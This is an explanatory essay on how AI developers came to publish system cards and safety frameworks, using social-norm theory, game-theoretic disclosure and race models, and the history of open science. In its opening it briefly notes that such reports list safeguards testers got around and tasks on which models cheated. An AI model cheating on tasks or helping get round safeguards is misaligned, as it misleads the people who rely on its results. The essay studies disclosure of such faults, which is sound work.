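# How Safety Testing and Disclosure Norms Arise Among AI Developers

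## What a norm is, and what it means for one to emerge

Frontier developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for the same customers, researchers and computer chips, and they spend billions of dollars to stay ahead of one another. Yet when one of them releases a new model, it usually also publishes a long report on the model's faults, such as dangerous requests that it answered, safeguards that testers got around and tasks on which it cheated. Rivals can read these reports too. Companies in other industries mostly disclose such things because a regulator makes them, but AI developers began doing so before any law required it.

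Developers publish reports on a model's abilities, safety tests and remaining risks, called system cards or, at some companies, model cards. They also publish safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some let third-party evaluators, organisations outside the company, test a model or review the company's claims about it. Developers have also adopted coordinated disclosure from software security, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately and publishes it after an agreed time. A few have published accounts of accidents with their own models. Scientists, chemical manufacturers and nuclear plant operators have comparable practices, some much older.

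The word "norm" can refer to anything from a routine to a statute, which makes it hard to say whether somebody designed these practices for the industry or whether they grew out of rivalry and imitation.

### Habit, convention, norm, pledge, law

*The Rules We Live By* (2006), the first chapter of Cristina Bicchieri's book *The Grammar of Society*, sorts regular behaviour by what people expect of each other. Bicchieri brushes her teeth every morning and would continue if most other people stopped, so this is a habit, however many people share it. A developer that measures a new model's programming skill before selling it has a habit in this sense, because its engineers need the measurement whatever rivals do.

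A convention does depend on other people. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes it as arguably the received view. Lewis started from coordination problems, situations in which people want to match their actions and could do so in more than one way. Some groups shake hands and others bow; either works if everyone does the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition, a regularity is a convention in a group when:

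- everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers general conformity, provided that all the others, or all but one, conform;
- everyone would have preferred conformity to some rival regularity, had the others been following that one instead.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The last item on the list makes a convention arbitrary.

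AI developers follow a convention when they report scores on the same public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A score means little to a customer unless rivals report results on the same test, though a different test might have worked as well. Breaking a convention mostly hurts the person who breaks it. Bicchieri describes a trader on a stock exchange floor who makes up her own hand signals. Nobody condemns her, but she fails to buy her shares.

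Following a social norm, by contrast, often goes against a person's narrow interest. In Bicchieri's definition, a rule for situations where interests partly conflict is a social norm in a group if enough members know the rule, know that it applies, and prefer to follow it only when they hold two beliefs. The first, which she calls an empirical expectation, is that enough others follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough others expect them to follow it. These beliefs are enough for some people, but others comply only if they also think that those who expect it may punish or reward them.

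Publishing bad results in a system card fits this description. A developer could leave them out and might sell more if it did. If it publishes them because it believes that rivals publish theirs, and that researchers, customers and governments think it should, then it is following a social norm. Many of the people who expect this of developers are outsiders who publish no system cards themselves. Bicchieri allows for this, because one group can impose a norm on another, whose members then conform mainly because they fear punishment or hope for reward.

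Under this definition, a norm can exist even when hardly anyone is seen obeying it. Bicchieri's example, from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and so earn a favour in return. They knew the rule of reciprocity and avoided situations where it would apply. A developer would be doing much the same if it called a powerful model an experimental preview and so put off the report that people expect with a full release.

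Bicchieri also considers conduct that nobody can observe directly. People then judge compliance by the visible consequences, so they may keep believing it is widespread while support for the norm dwindles. She suspects that such norms last longer than others for this reason, and that they may decay very fast once the extent of the cheating becomes public. Safety testing is largely conduct of this kind, because rivals see the published report but have to guess at the work behind it.

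A pledge is a public promise by a named party. For example, sixteen AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. The philosopher David Hume thought that promises rest on a convention. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, people who use a certain form of words express a resolution and expose themselves to a penalty if they fail to keep it. A pledge can therefore help where a norm is weak, because critics can hold a company to what it said, but it adds little if nobody penalises a broken promise.

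Officials penalise people who break laws. Bicchieri distinguishes legal rules, which carry formal sanctions, from social norms. People who break a norm may face gossip, open censure, ostracism or no penalty at all. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a law that requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

Practices move between these categories. Lewis expected conventions to turn into norms, because someone who breaks a convention acts against everybody's preferences, including their own, and so invites reproach. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert answered that this shows only a tendency, because people could in theory keep to a convention without thinking that anyone ought to. Bicchieri describes two ways the change happens. A convention can become a norm when breaking it harms third parties, which is why people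 blame a reckless driver but only pity the confused trader. It can also become a norm when following it sends a signal, as table manners did once aristocrats used them to tell who belonged. Benchmark reporting could become a norm in the first way. If a developer quietly ran a shared test under easier conditions than its rivals did, it would mislead buyers, and people would call that cheating.

### Human action without human design

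A norm emerges when it results from many separate decisions and no one with authority over all the parties laid it down. The Online Library of Liberty traces the idea to Adam Ferguson, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who described much of social life as "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Norman Barry's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* follows the idea from the medieval scholastics through Hume, Ferguson and Adam Smith to the Austrian economists Carl Menger and Friedrich Hayek.

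Menger's example was money. A farmer brings eggs to market and wants shoes, but the shoemaker does not want eggs. The farmer does better to accept a good that many people will take, such as salt, and trade it for shoes. Each person who accepts salt makes it a little easier to trade, which gives the next person more reason to accept it. Eventually nearly everyone accepts the same good as payment, though each person was only trying to get the things they wanted. This process needs no government and can happen quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that prisoners of war have settled on cigarettes as a currency without anyone directing them.

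Hayek, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), generalised this into a distinction between made and grown orders. He defined an order as any state of affairs regular enough that someone who knows part of it can form correct expectations about the rest. A made order, such as an army in battle formation, serves its maker's purpose and can be no more complex than its maker can grasp. A grown or spontaneous order, such as a language or a market, has no purpose of its own and can draw on facts that no single person knows, but people have less control over it. Hayek compared it to growing a crystal, where a chemist can set up the conditions in which atoms arrange themselves into a lattice but cannot put each atom in its place.

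Hayek distinguished the origin of an order from the origin of its rules. An order could still count as spontaneous if people had deliberately written every rule it rests on, because its particular content would depend on circumstances that the rule-writers did not know. Servant (2018), in *Spontaneous Growth, Use of Reason, and Constitutional Design*, argues that Hayek's praise of undesigned institutions and his belief in a consciously designed constitution complement each other, though commentators have often found them contradictory.

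Neither Menger nor Hayek gives much help in predicting where a norm will appear. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit tried to in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), where she matched types of norm to types of situation. Adrian Piper (1988), in her *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, gives an example of each:

- Norms of honour answer situations like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by letting the others down and all lose if everyone does so.
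- Norms of driving answer coordination problems.
- Norms of private property answer situations of inequality, in which one side already has more and wants to keep it.

All three situations have plausible counterparts among AI developers. Thorough testing takes time that a less careful rival can use to get ahead. Agreeing on a common format for results is a coordination problem. People tend to forget inequality, but a demanding testing standard suits companies that can already afford it and may keep out those that cannot.

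Ullmann-Margalit acknowledged the method's limit when she called her book "speculative sociology". Cass Sunstein stresses in his New Rambler review, *Where Do Norms Come From?*, that the book offers a plausible account of how a practice might have arisen, with no historical evidence. Piper was unsure whether the thesis went beyond a correlation between norms and situations. An industry may have had a problem that a norm would solve, but that is weak evidence about how it got the norm, because many problems go unsolved.

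### Sandefur's objection

The lawyer Timothy Sandefur, in Cato Unbound's *Four Problems with Spontaneous Order*, argues that the line between made and grown orders depends on the observer's viewpoint. When an executive imposes a new paperwork policy on a company, the policy is a made order within that company, but it is also one experiment among thousands in a market that nobody runs. Sandefur also uses the example of the American constitution. The judge Richard Posner called it a plan that experts wrote, and the economist Donald Boudreaux replied that its drafters had taken over a common law that had evolved over centuries. Sandefur thinks both were right, which makes the distinction hard to apply. If somebody made every part of a grown order, an observer can get either answer by choosing how much of it to look at.

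The objection has force in the case of AI, because people write every system card and a company's managers approve every safety framework. Each company designs its own practices, but the pattern across the industry comes from companies reacting to one another.

John Hasnas, a legal philosopher, answered in Cato Unbound that a made order has a final decision maker and a grown order has none. Sandefur then tried to identify the final decision maker in a corporation. The chief executive answers to the board, the board to the shareholders, and the shareholders react to sales, so perhaps millions of customers decide. Hasnas conceded that "final" had been a careless word and restated his test so that an order is made if some person or body has authority to make collective choices for the whole of it. On this test, a firm is still a made order when we consider the market in which it competes, because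 the market is a separate, grown order. The state that governs the market is made, and the world of states is grown.

This reply works, I think most readers will agree, but at a cost to anyone who likes the word "emergent".

Whether a norm is designed or emergent depends on which group one is describing. Anthropic's safety framework is a designed rule for Anthropic's staff. If other developers adopt similar frameworks and nobody had the power to require it, the practice is emergent across the industry. If a parliament then writes the practice into law, it becomes a designed rule for everyone in that country.

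Elaine Sternberg, writing for Econlib, also treats the absence of a coordinator as the defining feature, and she applies it strictly. She counts a committee's decision as designed even when no member wanted the result, because the members reached it by an agreed procedure. She also counts trade associations that police themselves as designed. By that standard, self-regulation, in which an industry sets and enforces rules for its own members, is designed even though no government takes part.

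The other half of Sandefur's case is stronger. Even if spontaneous orders are a distinct kind of thing, they are not necessarily good. His example in the Cato Unbound exchange is slavery, which no central authority created and reformers deliberately ended. Hasnas disputes parts of the history, but he accepts that a spontaneous order will contain injustice at any given moment. Likewise, a safety practice can spread through a whole industry and still test for the wrong things.

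### Designed by one, copied by others

Most of these practices fall between Menger's traders and a legislature. One company or research group deliberately writes a document, and others adopt it although no one can force them to. Bruce Caldwell, a historian of economics, writes in Cato Unbound that anyone may propose a rule, but rules are selected as people try them out and keep or drop them. Lucchini's *The Role of Social Norms in the Emergence of a Spontaneous Order* quotes a similar observation by the philosopher Francesco Guala, that groups often spontaneously copy successful institutions from one another.

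A norm entrepreneur is a person or body that invents a practice and works to get others to adopt it. None of Menger's traders was trying to create money, whereas a norm entrepreneur has the wider pattern in mind from the start. A norm that begins this way fits poorly with Sternberg's description of spontaneous order as the unintended coordination of intentional action. It does fit Hasnas's account, since a proposal that succeeds only as far as others accept it leaves nobody in charge. Whether anyone was in charge is also easier to test, because historians can usually establish who had authority over whom but have to guess at a company's intentions.

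Bicchieri points out that people who lack information, or the time to gather it, sensibly imitate those who seem to know better, as a new employee handles complaints the way older colleagues do. But everyone may then depend on the choices of one or a few first movers, and those choices may have been poor. A developer that has never tested a model for help with biological weapons has good reason to borrow a rival's procedure, but it will also copy any gaps in that procedure. The mere impression that most others do something can be enough to prompt imitation, and a small, vocal minority can create that impression.

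The number of participants also matters. The theory of grown orders was developed around languages and markets, where no single person has much influence. Peter Levine, a political theorist, notes that nobody can change English wholesale, and contrasts it with online commerce, which he calls "an archipelago of designed islands" such as Amazon and Google. Frontier AI looks more like online commerce. It has so few developers that one company's decision to publish or withhold a report is a visible share of the evidence the others have to go on, so a practice can spread or disappear faster than a language changes.

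### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to AI developers and to the older fields.

1. Who started the practice? Game theory can show how a norm might have arisen. Only the record shows whether a norm entrepreneur, an industry body or nobody in particular was behind it.

2. Why did others copy it? They may have wanted a common format, lacked a better idea of their own, or feared what people would think of them if they held out. A company that copied for want of a better idea will drop the practice when it finds one. A company that feared disapproval will keep it for as long as somebody is watching.

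3. What happens to those who break it? A developer that departs from a convention loses the benefit of matching the others. One that breaks a norm or a pledge faces blame, if anyone notices and cares, and one that breaks a law faces a penalty from the state.

4. Did it survive a conflict with commercial interest? Habits and conventions serve the people who follow them, so years of compliance prove little if complying was cheap. The telling moments are those when a company stood to lose a launch date, a contract or its lead over a rival by keeping to the practice, and had to choose.

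## When rivals have reason to test and disclose

Publishing a product's faults can be profitable, even for a company that has no legal duty to do so and cares only about money. Economists have worked out when, using models in which each company does whatever is most profitable given what it expects the others to do. Real developers have other motives too. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) find a purely profit-seeking company implausible, but they mostly assume one anyway as a kind of worst case, because staff and managers' concern for other people will nearly always push a company towards more care.

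### Silence as bad news

Buyers may suspect a company that discloses nothing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unraveling. Suppose many firms sell AI models whose safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each firm knows its own model's score and can prove it for free, but cannot fake it. Buyers pay a price equal to the score they believe a model has, so a model they rate at 0.7 sells for 0.7.

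If no firm discloses, buyers assume each model is average and pay 0.5. Each firm that scores above 0.5 can then get a better price by proving its score. Once those firms have disclosed, the silent firms' scores all lie between 0 and 0.5, so buyers pay them 0.25. Firms between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by disclosing, and the price paid to those still silent drops to 0.125. This continues, without anyone requiring disclosure, until every firm except the very worst has published its score.

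Real markets often fall well short of full disclosure, and why they do is a central question in Dranove and Jin's (2010) survey, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a rule requiring restaurants in Los Angeles County to display their hygiene grades. If unraveling had worked there, only the restaurants with the worst hygiene would have had anything to lose from the rule.

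One reason firms stay silent is the cost of disclosure, which Robert Verrecchia added to the theory in 1983. Suppose disclosure costs c. If all firms below some score x stay silent, buyers pay them x/2 on average. The firm exactly at x is indifferent when x − c = x/2, so x = 2c. With c = 0.1, every firm below 0.2 stays silent, which is one fifth of the market. The cost can be the expense of writing a report or the value of what rivals learn from it. The priority rule rewards scientists for sharing such information, but a developer needs some other reward.

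Buyers may also be unsure whether a silent firm has anything to report, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose that half the firms have tested their models and half have not, and that an untested firm cannot prove that it hasn't tested. Let x be the score below which tested firms keep quiet. The silent group then contains all the untested firms, with an average score of 0.5, and a fraction x of the tested ones, with an average of x/2. Together they average (0.5 + x²/2) / (1 + x). The borderline firm gets the same price whether or not it discloses, so this average must equal x. That gives x² + 2x − 1 = 0, or x ≈ 0.41. About two fifths of the tested firms therefore stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them from the untested ones. If nine firms in ten had tested, the cut-off would fall to 0.24.

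Firms also choose whether to test. A firm that tests can publish a good score and withhold a bad one. On average this option is worth (1 − x)²/2, where x is the price buyers pay a firm that publishes no score. It is worth 0.125 if nobody else tests, about 0.17 if half the others do, and 0.5 if all of them do, because buyers then treat silence as a score of zero. If a test costs 0.2, a firm will pay for one only if it expects at least about two thirds of the others to test. With the same costs and the same buyers, an industry can therefore settle into either nobody testing or everybody testing and publishing, depending on whether people expect tests.

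A law that forces companies to publish their test results, but not to test, could discourage testing. If a firm has to publish even a bad score, it earns 0.5 on average when it tests, before paying for the test. If buyers assume that silent firms have not tested, a firm that skips the test also earns 0.5 and avoids that cost.

All of this assumes that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this kind of inference with a simple game. One player, the sender, chose whether to reveal private information, and the other, the receiver, then had to act with or without it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated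 feedback. Buyers of AI models seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out what a company left out.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) argues that a company can fill model cards with favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. Food labels had the same problem. Makers of healthier products tended to label them voluntarily, and makers of less healthy ones often didn't, until compulsory labels showed shoppers the bad features.

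Buyers must also be willing to pay for safety. Askell and colleagues suggest they might not be, because few customers can judge how safe a complex AI system is and because some of the harm falls on other people, as when a car's faulty brakes endanger pedestrians. A model that would help a stranger make a weapon may still be worth its full price to an honest customer. Unraveling should therefore do more to improve reliability, which customers notice, than to prevent the catastrophic misuse that most worries safety researchers.

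### Publishing in company

Now suppose there are just two developers, and a safety report is worth more if both publish, because readers can compare results and each company can use the other's tests. If both publish, each gets 4. A company that publishes alone gets 1, since the press has only one list of faults to quote. A company that doesn't publish gets 3 whatever the other does.

Both companies publishing is stable, because a company that switched to silence would get 3 instead of 4. Both staying silent is also stable, because a company that switched to publishing would get 1 instead of 3. A company that thinks its rival will publish with probability p expects 4p + (1 − p) from publishing, which exceeds the 3 it gets from silence only if p is above 2/3. If it thinks its rival has an even chance of publishing, it stays silent, although both companies would be better off if both published.

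More companies make this harder. Suppose there are five, and the payoff of 4 requires all of them to publish. If a developer thinks each of the other four has an independent 90% chance of publishing, the chance that all four publish is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just too low to justify publishing itself.

Promises help here. A company that plans to stay silent gets 3 whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by lying about its plans, and its rival has reason to believe it when it promises to publish. Reducing the loss from publishing alone also helps. If a company that published alone got 2 instead of 1, it would have reason to publish whenever the probability of its rival publishing was above one half.

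### When silence pays best

Changing one of the numbers makes those promises worthless. Suppose a company gets 5 if it stays silent while its rival publishes, perhaps because it spends the testing time on its next model and picks up customers who have read about the rival's faults. Each company now does better by staying silent whatever its rival does, getting 5 instead of 4 if the rival publishes and 3 instead of 1 if it doesn't. So both stay silent and get 3, though both would get 4 if they published, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would promise to publish if that got the other to do so, but it would then do better by breaking the promise.

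Developers meet again with every new model, though, so each can threaten to punish the other for cheating. Suppose that each company publishes as long as the other has kept its side, and stops forever once it discovers a breach. Let d, the discount factor, be the weight that a company gives to the next round compared with this one, and let k be the number of rounds it takes to discover a breach. A company that keeps its side gets 4 in every round, while one that cheats gets 5 for k rounds and 3 from then on. The average payoff per round, weighted by d, is 4 for keeping its side and 5 − 2d^k for cheating, so cooperation can last if d^k is at least 1/2.

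With a discount factor of d = 0.95, the threat works as long as the companies discover a breach within 13 rounds. If each round also carries a 10% chance that one side pulls decisively ahead and the contest ends, the effective discount factor falls to 0.855, and they have to discover a breach within 4 rounds. The chance that someone will soon win the race therefore weakens cooperation, even if every company is as patient as before.

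Secrecy affects k. Rivals notice a missing report on the day of the release, but they may need years to discover that a polished report rests on hurried tests. So the threat is much better at getting developers to publish reports than at getting them to test carefully.

I think the punishment is the weakest part of the explanation. Developers would respond to a careless rival by becoming careless themselves, which would leave everyone worse off, so a developer that cheats might reasonably expect the others not to follow through. Permanent silence from the start is also stable for any d, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely.

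Askell and colleagues, who all worked with OpenAI at the time, list five factors that help rivals cooperate on responsible development. Each corresponds to something in these examples:

- High trust is the probability p that the rival will publish.
- Shared upside is the 4 that each gets if both publish. Raise it to 4.5 and d^k need only reach 1/4.
- Shared downside is the poor result when both hold back. Lower that 3 to 2 and d^k need only reach 1/3.
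- Low advantage means a smaller reward for cheating. Cut the 5 to 4.5 and the requirement is again 1/3.
- Low exposure means that publishing alone costs less. It has no effect on whether established cooperation lasts, but it matters a lot for who dares to start.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggests that companies could correct misconceptions about AI development, do research together, open more of their work to oversight and reward those who meet standards, though competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves. It also questions the advantage of being first. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and know more about customers and regulation, and if these advantages outweigh those of being first, cutting corners for speed gains little. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and denies that the race to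 artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is against the racer's own interest because it raises the risks to the racer and makes opponents more likely to race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how volunteers behaved in such a race, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the rules. In each round a player chooses Safe, which moves their company forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves it by 1.5 but adds to the chance of losing all their winnings at the end. From the fifth round onwards, the race ends after each round with probability 0.2. The volunteers' choices depended on what the opponent had just done, as the repeated game requires. They also depended on the state of the race, and players who fell behind took more risks. That is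 a problem for any system of threats, because a company that is behind may cut corners even when nobody has broken an agreement. In this experiment, however, a player's unsafe choices put only their own company at risk.

### What rivals learn from a disclosure

Information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A larger μ makes capability matter more, relative to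 skipping precautions, in determining which team wins.

With two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity and weight of skill | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. When all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its level of precaution, s, to its lead divided by e. If it is ahead by 0.2 and e = 1, it sets s at 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. Teams with no information can't tell that the race is close, so they have no reason to react to it. The order of the other two cases varies. When enmity and μ are both low, sharing everything is safer than each team knowing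 only its own capability. Adding competitors can increase risk more than adding information does. With e = 1, μ = 2 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60%.

This model covers only knowledge about capability. Knowledge of safety methods has a different effect, which follows from the same formulas. Suppose both teams learn a technique that halves the speed they lose by taking precautions. The winner is now the team with the highest c − s/2, which is also the team with the highest 2c − s, so the technique has the same effect as doubling μ. With e = 1 and μ = 1, it cuts the risk from 67% to 42% even if both teams know both capabilities.

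A typical system card contains both kinds of information. Instructions for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons make it easier for other developers to be careful. A high score on a hard programming test shows them how far behind they are. A developer could publish the instructions and withhold the score, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

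Some safety warnings also reveal what a model can do, because a model has to be good at something to be dangerous. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that has proof of a hazard and must decide whether to announce it. A public warning lets defenders fix the weakness, but it also suggests to a rival that the developer has made progress, and the rival may speed up in response.

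In Ding's numerical example, 70% of developers with such proof are technically advanced, and the rival gains by speeding up if it thinks the developer is more than 60% likely to be advanced. Being chased reduces an advanced developer's payoff by 3 and any other developer's by 1, so advanced developers warn less often, in 18% of cases against 28% for the rest. This lowers the share of advanced developers among those who warn to exactly 60%. At that share the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after 61% of warnings.

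A large enough reward for warnings raises the reporting rates to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, which makes the risk of an accident higher than if nobody could warn. Adding a confidential channel to the defenders alongside public warnings works better. With the original reward, it cuts the rival's response to a public warning from 61% to 8%, and more developers of both kinds report. Ding assumes that the rival cannot observe the confidential reports, which may be optimistic in an industry whose staff change employers often.

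It is harder to establish how strongly real developers react to such signals. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But Ding says public records are not enough to establish whether OpenAI changed its release schedule after Anthropic warned in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software.

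### When a disaster would hit everyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that companies may not slow down by themselves even when the danger is great. In its model, if the winner gains a large advantage and everyone shares the catastrophe, players deploy early no matter how large the catastrophe is. For example, a company that is sure its rival will go ahead regardless may face the same disaster whether it races or waits. The size of the disaster then doesn't affect its choice, and only the prize for being first does. The number of rivals also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. It also finds that commitment devices, which bind a firm to its word, can help in some conditions.

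Much depends on whether a company makes itself safer by slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a case where it does. Two firms choose how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed below their maximum. There is no danger as long as the leading firm stays level with safety knowledge or behind it. Once that firm gets ahead, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A firm can race at full speed or "pace", advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

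In one of their examples, safety advances at half of full speed, and a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. The risk from racing is a constant rate of disaster per unit of time. Below a rate of 0.5, lasting restraint is impossible. Above 1, pacing is stable but always racing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are stable, and which one the firms follow depends on what they expect of each other, much as in the publishing game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 1. Higher risk and greater patience both favour restraint.

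Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress, so that each sees what its rival has built only when the rival deploys it, after a delay. A firm that discovers a breach races from then on. If the disaster rate is a constant 0.6 and the other numbers are unchanged, pacing survives only if the delay is below about 0.09 units of time. At a rate of 0.9 the limit is about 0.61 units, long enough for a racing firm to more than triple its profits if its rival stood still. At rates of 1 or more, pacing can survive any delay. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is real but moderate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance to an embedded evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

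That advice seems to contradict the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where knowledge of rivals' capabilities raised the danger. But their teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and adjust, so a firm that sees a rival show restraint can do the same. Developers that release several models a year look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, unless they believe that the next model will decide the race.

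Even then, more transparency is not always better. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms that can each stop permanently, but that learn of the other's stop only after a random delay. In the paper's example, the race can continue forever if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time.

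In the next case, each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. In one example, continued racing is very dangerous and each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at only about 8%. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, both firms can still stop at once, on trust, because waiting for proof would be too risky. If news arrives a little faster, each firm would rather keep going until it has seen the other stop, so neither stops and disaster is certain. A firm is better off stopping first and counting on a rational rival to follow only when the average delay drops below about 0.6 units.

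## Science: how publishing became the rule, and when physicists stopped

Scientists compete as hard as many companies do, yet they share their results with their rivals. A chemist who publishes a new method lets other laboratories use it to beat her to the next discovery. Before the seventeenth century, most Europeans who studied nature kept their results to themselves. Alchemists hid their recipes, and guilds often required craftsmen to keep the techniques of their trade secret. Sociologists, economists and philosophers who have tried to explain the change disagree about whether scientists share because others expect it of them or because sharing benefits them.

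### Recognition as the only property

The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, named four norms that he thought scientists felt bound by:

- Universalism: scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it.
- "Communism", in the sense of common ownership: findings belong to the community, so scientists must communicate them.
- Disinterestedness: scientists answer to expert colleagues, which keeps self-interest from corrupting their work, whatever their private motives.
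- Organized skepticism: scientists hold back judgment until they have examined the evidence and the logic.

Merton inferred these rules from scientists' writings and from their indignation when somebody broke one, since nobody had written them down as a code. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English natural philosopher, left important discoveries unpublished and gained nothing by it. The novelist Aldous Huxley admired his genius but thought him selfish and antisocial. Merton took this criticism as evidence of a norm, because Huxley was treating the discoveries as something Cavendish owed to other people.

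If a discovery belongs to everyone, its author keeps only the recognition, and scientists fight over that. Merton argued in a 1957 paper that vanity could not fully explain priority disputes, such as the one between Newton and Leibniz over the calculus, because friends and onlookers with nothing to gain joined in. They were defending the priority rule, which gives all the credit to whoever publishes a discovery first. *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen, 2017) repeats Merton's quotation from the astronomer François Arago, who thought that priority could depend on hours or even minutes.

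Merton believed that fraud was almost absent from science because other experts check results. But experts can't check whether a colleague is sharing everything, since they don't know what she has found. Heesen cites surveys in which more than 90% of scientists recognised the norm of sharing, but a smaller majority consistently followed it. Ian Mitroff, who interviewed scientists studying the Apollo moon rocks, reported in 1974 that they also saw good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting unfinished work from theft.

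Merton thought the norm was also incompatible with treating technology as private property, and he cited an 1897 American court decision that let an inventor withhold an invention from the public. Some scientists responded by patenting their own work to make sure the public could use it.

### A jigsaw puzzle without a foreman

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argued that people can coordinate without a director by sharing their results. He compared scientists with women shelling peas. The women would shell just as many peas if each worked in a separate room, so they are not coordinating. But if scientists were cut off from one another, each would soon run out of worthwhile problems.

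Polanyi compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle. If an organiser gives each helper a share of the pieces to assemble alone, few of the pieces will fit together. The helpers do far better if they work in sight of one another, so that each can respond whenever someone else places a piece. A foreman who directed every move would reduce the group to what one person can think of. Polanyi likened the helpers' coordination to a market, where people adjust to prices as scientists adjust to published results. In Hayek's terms, science organised this way is a grown order, meaning one that forms without anyone designing it.

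In Polanyi's republic, scientists exercise authority over each other. Referees reject papers, and universities appoint people whom other scientists respect. Each scientist can judge work in fields next to her own, and scientists in those fields can judge work a little further away. These overlaps maintain a common standard from astronomy to medicine.

Polanyi's main evidence against central planning was an episode that began in 1945, when the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. After a year of committee work, the Society recommended seven new schools of research. One was for analytic chemistry, yet nobody at Manchester ever mentioned it to Polanyi, who was a professor of physical chemistry there. He concluded that a central authority cannot improve on scientists' own choices, but one committee is weak evidence for that, particularly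 one that could only make recommendations.

Polanyi's theory also assumes that scientists publish their results. The helpers in his puzzle example work in full view of one another, and he shows how much they gain from it. But a helper who hoped to win a prize for finishing a corner might hide a few pieces. Something must have made it worthwhile for scientists to share what they could have kept secret.

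### Patrons who could not judge the mathematics

The economic historian Paul David (2001), in *From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'*, looked for the origin of open science in the courts of Renaissance princes. He accepted that openness helps science by reducing duplicated work and letting others check results quickly. But its usefulness today would explain its origin only if someone had foreseen these benefits and established openness to get them, and David found no one who had.

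Princes kept scholars partly for practical work such as ballistics and map-making, where a ruler might want discoveries kept secret. They also had reasons that David calls ornamental. A famous scholar made a court look magnificent, and for that the world had to hear about the discoveries. Galileo named the moons of Jupiter after the Medici family and urged his patron, Cosimo II de' Medici, to send telescopes to other rulers so that they could see the moons too.

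In the sixteenth century natural philosophy became more mathematical, and patrons could no longer tell an expert from a fraud. Choosing badly was embarrassing, and dangerous if the scholar turned out to be a heretic. So patrons came to rely on what other mathematicians thought of a scholar. Mathematicians needed patrons, so they had to show some of their work to peers who could judge it. They wrote to each other about new techniques, set public problems and held contests.

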